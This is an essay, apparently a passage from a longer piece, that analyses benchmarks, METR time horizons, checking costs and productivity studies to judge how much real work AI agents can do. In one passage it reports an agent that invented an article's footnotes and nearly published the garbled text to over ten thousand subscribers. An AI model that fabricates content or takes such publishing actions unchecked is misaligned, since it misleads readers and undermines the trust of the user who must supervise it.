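In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on a new round with those two models and four others. None of the six met Epoch's standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

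This result warrants caution because Epoch is one small research organisation, and its staff wrote the tasks, set the standards and judged the work. More importantly, "none" partly reflects how Epoch chose the tasks. Before the October round, it removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops the tasks that models can do, models will keep failing it even as they take over more of the work.

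An earlier attempt shows more clearly how much of a person's time a failure can take. In February, the researcher Anson Ho tried to hand three of his own tasks to AI, as he describes in Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). He gave Claude Opus 4.5 about forty comments, over two rounds, on an article it had drafted. It fixed some problems but introduced others, and he thought he would be better off rewriting the piece himself. He also asked agents to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites, a tedious job that takes him about two hours. One agent invented the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the garbled text to more than ten thousand subscribers. Because he had to watch it, the agent didn't save him any time even while it was working.

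### Why benchmark scores are so much higher

These results are hard to reconcile with scores on some well-known benchmarks. GPT-5.2 matched human experts on OpenAI's GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from many occupations, but completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index. Ho's explanation is that benchmarks have to be quick to run and easy to grade, so they favour well-defined tasks that come with everything needed to do them. The Remote Labor Index also includes a lot of audio, video and 3D work, which is hard for models that mostly handle text.

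How much AI work is usable also depends on the standard for success. In *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, Bove (2026) reports that MIT researchers had people with relevant job experience judge AI output on thousands of text-based tasks. They found that most of the time it was just "minimally sufficient", which may be enough for an internal memo but not for a brochure.

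Partial credit raises scores too. On 17 November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional assignments, at about 5% of the cost per task (IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026)). This is OpenAI's own claim, and the score includes credit for unfinished assignments. Employers can use it to choose between the two models, but not to estimate how many assignments either will finish.

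Individual users sometimes report much better results. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* describes how Fable 5.2 turned a tiny keyboard with a few lights into a game console. From one prompt and without help, the model read the code of two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six games for it. The post describes the model as almost as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer, with important gaps. This can be consistent with Epoch's result, because somebody who asks for an impressive game will be happy with many different games, while an employer usually needs one particular thing to be right.

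### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, which Tadepalli's model relies on, is probably the most quoted measure of what agents can do. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to a model's results on many tasks, mostly in software. In simplified form, the curve is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the time a skilled person needs, $h$ is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time) and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

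*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. But employers need workers who succeed more than half the time. Setting $p$ to 80% gives a horizon of $h/4^{1/\beta}$, which is always shorter because the model succeeds more often on shorter, easier tasks. The table shows the 80% horizon for a model with a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, using illustrative values of $\beta$.

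| Steepness ($\beta$) | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 hours | 3.7 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 1 | 4 hours | 51 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1 hour | 2.7 minutes | 6 seconds |

So the same model could do two days of work or ten minutes, depending on how many failures the employer can tolerate. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent can work unattended, and the agent may finish the task much sooner.

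METR warns that it can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its current tasks, because too few of them are long enough. A correction to its method in March 2026 lowered its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

Horizons differ greatly between kinds of work, which is a bigger problem for counting workers. Ho cites a METR finding that they are 40 to 100 times shorter when the model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. A five-hour horizon would shrink to between three and eight minutes, which fits the agents' trouble with Ho's two-hour copying job.

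Freelance work may have no horizon. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer, and if anything it rises slightly. Agents fail at some tasks that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, and finish in minutes some programming or digital art that would take a person hours. The MIT researchers also found a fairly flat relationship between length and success in their preliminary results. When the curve is nearly flat, $\beta$ is close to zero and the formula gives absurd answers, as the last row of the table suggests. Length is a good guide to difficulty in software, but elsewhere an employer can't use it to predict which projects an agent will get right.

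### When poor work saves labor

Suppose a studio gives all its projects to agents. An employee checks every result and redoes the ones that aren't good enough. Let $c$ be the time that checking takes, as a share of the time the project would take by hand, and let $a$ be the share of results accepted. Compared with doing everything by hand, the employee's time is

$$c+(1-a)$$

This is less than 1 only if $a$ is greater than $c$, so agents save time only if the share of work accepted is larger than the share of time spent checking.

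If checking takes 10% as long as doing the work, the employee spends a little over an hour checking an 11.5-hour project. The next table shows the results for different acceptance rates.

| Share accepted | Human time, compared with no agents | Most work that 1,000 people can finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 107.5% | As much as 930 people |
| 15.8% | 94.2% | As much as 1,062 people |
| 50% | 60% | As much as 1,667 people |
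| 90% | 20% | As much as 5,000 people |
| 100% | 10% | As much as 10,000 people |

At October 2025's acceptance rate, the studio would have been better off without agents. Fable 5's rate is 13 percentage points higher, and with it the studio saves 5.8% of its labor. The formula doesn't include the number of chips, so with 1,000 employees and a billion free agents, the studio would still finish only as many additional projects as 62 more workers would, unless the extra computing raised the acceptance rate or made checking faster.

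The 10% figure for checking time is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If checking took 20% of the time, using Fable 5 would also waste labor. Checking a translation may take nearly as long as translating, but anyone can see in a second that a file won't open.

Using a second AI to check the work doesn't yet work well for this kind of project. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25%. Even if the judge accepted every project that people did, about two-thirds of the projects it accepted would have been unacceptable. It has to open the files in professional software and inspect them, which agents do badly.

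The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because employees can often repair a bad result instead of starting again. If a repair takes a share $r$ of the time for the whole project, the total becomes

$$c+(1-a)r$$

If repairs take half as long as the project, even an acceptance rate of 2.5% would cut human time to 59% of the original. Epoch's models met 65% of the requirements, so some of their work is plausibly worth repairing. But $r$ can also be close to 1, as Ho found with the article, or higher once he counts the time he spent on comments.

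Employees can also learn what to delegate. Suppose all of Fable 5's successes were in an easily recognised quarter of the projects. The agent would then succeed on 63% of that quarter, and the studio could do the other three quarters by hand, with no agent output to check. The studio would save about 13% of its labor instead of 5.8%. Most people presumably already use AI this way, giving it tasks it has done well before.

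The calculation is also too optimistic because it assumes that the employee never accepts a bad result. If the employee accepts the bathroom picture with nothing behind it, or the experiment with the bad token limit, the mistake harms whoever relies on that work later.

### What companies get out of it

Agents should help most in software development, because tests make the work easy to check. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, who found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

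Amdahl's law could explain the gap. If coding is 36% of the work of producing a release, and the rest, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code, goes no faster, then coding 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole by 30%. Developers may also now write more code than each release needs. In both cases, counting lines of code greatly overestimates how much extra software reaches users. The missing downloads suggest that even the extra releases aren't worth as much to them.

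According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed still required human intervention. An agent that stops at midnight to wait for an answer gets little done before morning, so estimates that assume agents work around the clock overstate how much of this longer work they do.

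The effects on whole companies are still small. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises an international survey of executives in which 78% of firms said they use AI. The executives reported almost no net effect on employment over three years and estimated that AI had added 0.2 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. Over three years this comes to about 0.6%, or the output of 600,000 people in an economy with 100 million workers, which is far less than the chips could supply in theory. These figures are only the executives' estimates, and most of them probably have no good way of measuring the effects.

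Studies of individual workers find larger effects. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) cites a study of 5,172 customer support agents, in which AI assistance increased the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%. A call centre with 1,000 agents would gain as much by hiring 150 more. In an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 organisations, active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less a week on email, or 5% of a working week. The researchers didn't detect any wider change in which tasks people did. Whether the employer benefits depends on what people do with the time they save.

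These studies examine assistants that help people, and some of the data are several years old in a field that changes within months. They are better evidence of how slowly savings on a task become savings for a firm than of what the latest agents can do.

### Is there work for hundreds of millions of agents?

Li and Bye's lower revenue estimate is $2.6 trillion a year. In a survey that Orrell cites, US executives expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. At that rate, reaching $2.6 trillion would require customers with a combined 1.3 billion employees, more than a third of the world's workers.

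Demand is growing fast, though. Understanding AI (2026) reports that AI industry revenue reached an annual rate of $345 billion in October 2026, 4.2 times the rate a year earlier. If it keeps growing at that pace, it will reach about $1.8 trillion by the end of 2027 and $2.6 trillion a few months later. This comparison overstates demand for running models, because the $345 billion covers the whole industry and Li and Bye's figure covers only running models. Still, the growth suggests that a glut of agents isn't inevitable.

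Among 85,000 customers of the payments company Ramp, the growth comes mostly from existing buyers spending more. The share of customers paying for Anthropic's services has barely risen since July, and the share paying for OpenAI's has been flat since mid-2025. But those who bought from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 spent about ten times as much a year later.

Agents account for much of this. In July, OpenAI's coding agent Codex used 63% of the tokens of OpenAI's enterprise users, although only 17% of those users worked with it. If the rest used it as much, their total token use would quadruple without any new customers. The actual increase may be smaller, because the people with the most work for a coding agent probably adopted it first.

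Li and Bye's estimate is also uncertain because it uses current prices, and Roodman and Bye think the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year. If agents became 13 times cheaper and nothing else changed, the same hardware would earn $200 to $400 billion, roughly what the industry earns now. Earnings would actually fall less than that, because more efficient programs would also give the owner more agents to sell.

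Human attention could run out before the demand for cheap work does. Li and Bye's lower estimate is that the agents will work as many hours as 140 million full-time employees. Suppose they attempt as much work per hour as people, checking takes 10% of the time, and reviewers accept results at Fable 5's rate:

| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Work attempted, in full-time workers | 140 million | 700 million |
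| People needed to check it | 14 million | 70 million |
| Work accepted, in full-time workers | 22 million | 111 million |
| Gain after subtracting the checkers | 8 million | 41 million |

At the 2025 acceptance rate of 2.5%, the lower estimate would be a loss of more than 10 million workers. Even in the better case, the upper estimate would require 70 million people to check the work, and the United States has only about 100 million knowledge workers.

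These numbers give a sense of scale but aren't a forecast, because agents won't spend all their time on freelance design, and in programming the tests do much of the checking. Hundreds of millions of agents as capable as Fable 5 might add the work of tens of millions of people, if tens of millions of others had time to review the results.

### Rising acceptance and slow firms

People who expect much larger effects can reply that the acceptance rate is rising quickly. The odds of acceptance (accepted projects divided by rejected ones) rose about sevenfold in less than eight months. Another sevenfold rise would bring the rate to 58%. If checking takes 10% of the time needed to do the work by hand, human time would then fall to about half. This extrapolates from two points, and part of the rise came from the better setup, so the next sevenfold rise may take longer. But small improvements matter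 a great deal near the threshold. Hong and colleagues expect the same at Epoch, where a model that gets two-thirds of a task right saves little time, and people hand the task over once the model reliably gets all of it right.

Ho was more cautious about how far this goes. In February he gave even odds that AI would manage each of his three tasks by dates ranging from late 2027 to early 2029. He didn't expect to lose his job then, because his work would shift to whatever AI still did badly. For example, if Claude learned to write good interview questions in advance, the hard part of a podcast would become asking the right follow-up questions.

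The other half of the reply is that firms reorganise slowly, so flat productivity doesn't prove that agents are useless. This is reasonable, because an employee who saves two hours on email can't change what the department does, and a company that gets three times as much code needs new ways to review it before it can ship three times as many products. In the office experiment, workers saved time on one task, but the division of labour didn't change.

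However, firms' slowness to reorganise can't explain the test results. The Center for AI Safety and Epoch didn't have to reorganise anything to accept a good floor plan or article, and they still rejected most of what the agents delivered. If reorganisation were the main obstacle, agents would pass tests like these while productivity stayed flat. That already seems to be true of simple charts at Epoch, and perhaps of much programming, but for most of the other kinds of work in these tests, the agents' output isn't good enough yet.
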